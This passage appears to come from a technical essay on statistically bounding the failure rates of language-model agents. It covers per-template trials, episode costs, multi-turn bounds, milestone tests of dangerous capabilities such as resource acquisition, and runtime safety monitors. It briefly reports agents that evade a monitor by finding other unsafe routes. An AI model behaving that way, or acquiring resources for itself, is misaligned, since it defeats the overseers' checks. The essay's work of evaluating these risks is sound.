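Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a count of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure probability. With ρ = 0.1, this raises the bound for the 3,000 clean episodes from 0.10% to about 0.20%. But testers can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because all the results are the same. If they don't want to guess ρ, they can count each template as one trial, which leaves 120 trials and a bound of 2.5%.

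If the 120 complaints are the whole distribution, the 3,000 messages represent it fairly and the bound of 0.001 holds without correction. The intervals from Wang and colleagues are valid in this sense, because they describe conversations built from a fixed list of 100 questions per goal. If the 120 complaints are only examples of what customers might complain about, the shop needs to correct the bound.

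A tester who respects the groups may have no guarantee to report. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how much of the scoring of agents a model judge can take over while its error rate stays below a limit. Two methods that count each task only once could not certify any automation on any of seven real data sets, which ranged in size from 7 to 382 tasks.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. This gives an interval of 0.33–3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the failure rate per answer cannot be calculated from the published numbers. Likewise, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply,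 has carried out only one trial.

### What an episode costs

Simulated robots can often complete thousands of episodes with little computation. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model changes this. They used a classic simulation of segregation, in which agents on a 20-by-20 grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, all the agents counted similar neighbours by a simple rule. In the other, a single agent used a language model running on the researchers' own machine to do the counting.

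A statistical model checker estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.1. Both versions needed only 20 runs, and their results were indistinguishable. The ordinary version took about 2 seconds in total, while the language-model version took 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) because each of its runs called the language model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

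At that speed, 3,000 runs would take 15 days on the same machine instead of five minutes, and three million would take 42 years. Running episodes in parallel saves time, but testers still have to pay for the computing. Twenty runs were enough here because the average varied little from run to run, but they are far too few to test for rare failures. The shortcuts that Jones, Angell and their colleagues use for rare harmful answers apply to single replies, not to long tasks with tools.

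Blando and colleagues also found that some smaller models got stuck while generating tool calls. A test therefore needs a time limit and a rule for scoring unfinished episodes. Leaving unfinished episodes out of the count would hide the cases where the agent stopped working.

### Adding up a conversation turn by turn

Testing whole conversations takes a lot of computation, so an alternative is to test single turns and combine the results. If each turn stays safe with probability at least 0.9, whatever happened in earlier turns, then the probability that 20 turns all stay safe is at least 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

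They sort the states of a conversation into groups, called modes, and bound the risk within a mode separately from the risk of moving between modes. Suppose a turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability 0.98, and a turn that moves to another mode is safe with probability 0.7. A conversation with 17 turns within modes and three moves between them is then safe with probability at least 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. That is twice the simple product but still far too low for a safety claim.

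Another of their bounds assumes *safety persistence*, meaning that in every safe state, the next turn is safe and keeps most of the distance to the unsafe region with probability at least β. With β = 0.98, 20 turns are all safe with probability at least 0.67. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues estimated β by sampling, but a sample of states cannot show that the condition holds in every safe state. They also prove that the simple product cannot be improved without such assumptions, because in some systems each turn is an independent risk. The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a reference message, not those who gradually steer a conversation.

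Testing single turns requires as many turns as testing whole conversations. To keep the failure probability of a 20-turn conversation below 0.001, each turn must fail with probability at most 0.00005, and showing this takes about 60,000 turns without a failure. A test of 3,000 whole conversations contains the same number of turns and needs no assumption about how single-turn results combine. It can also reveal failures that no single turn contains. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe although every exchange is acceptable by itself.

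Multiplying probabilities looks more promising when the dangerous outcome requires a series of successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure during the full task sends it back to the beginning, then with 97.5% confidence it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that bound for only 10 attempts.

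The calculation requires a limit on the agent's chance of success at each milestone that holds after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose a hidden factor lets an agent succeed at everything in one campaign out of ten and at nothing in the others. Two milestones tested separately would each have a 10% success rate, and multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both in a row, but the true chance is 10%. The prepared starting states must also be at least as favourable to the agent as those it reaches by itself, and the test does not check this.

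### Monitors and learned models

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The most mature enforcement method was monitoring agents while they work, but the guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. No method combined sound and complete guarantees with scalability, a faithful specification and an agent that remains useful.

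In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Expressing the safety property formally is also difficult. On one benchmark, only about 25–34% of the formal specifications that language models produced from ordinary language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, because each claim rests on one or two studies.

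Sampling whole episodes does not require a dynamics model, but some monitors use one. ProbGuard and AgentGuard, which Dantas and colleagues searched for by name, learn a probabilistic model from an agent's recorded behaviour. They then use probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, so that an operator can step in beforehand.

To keep the model small, such a system has to treat many different situations as the same state. If the way the agent reached a state affects what it does next, the calculated probability can be wrong, as happened when Coppola and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of single steps. The model can also understate the risk of rare failures. If none of 3,000 recorded episodes reached an unsafe state, the model has no observed step into one and may put the risk at zero, although the episodes support only an upper bound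 of 0.001.
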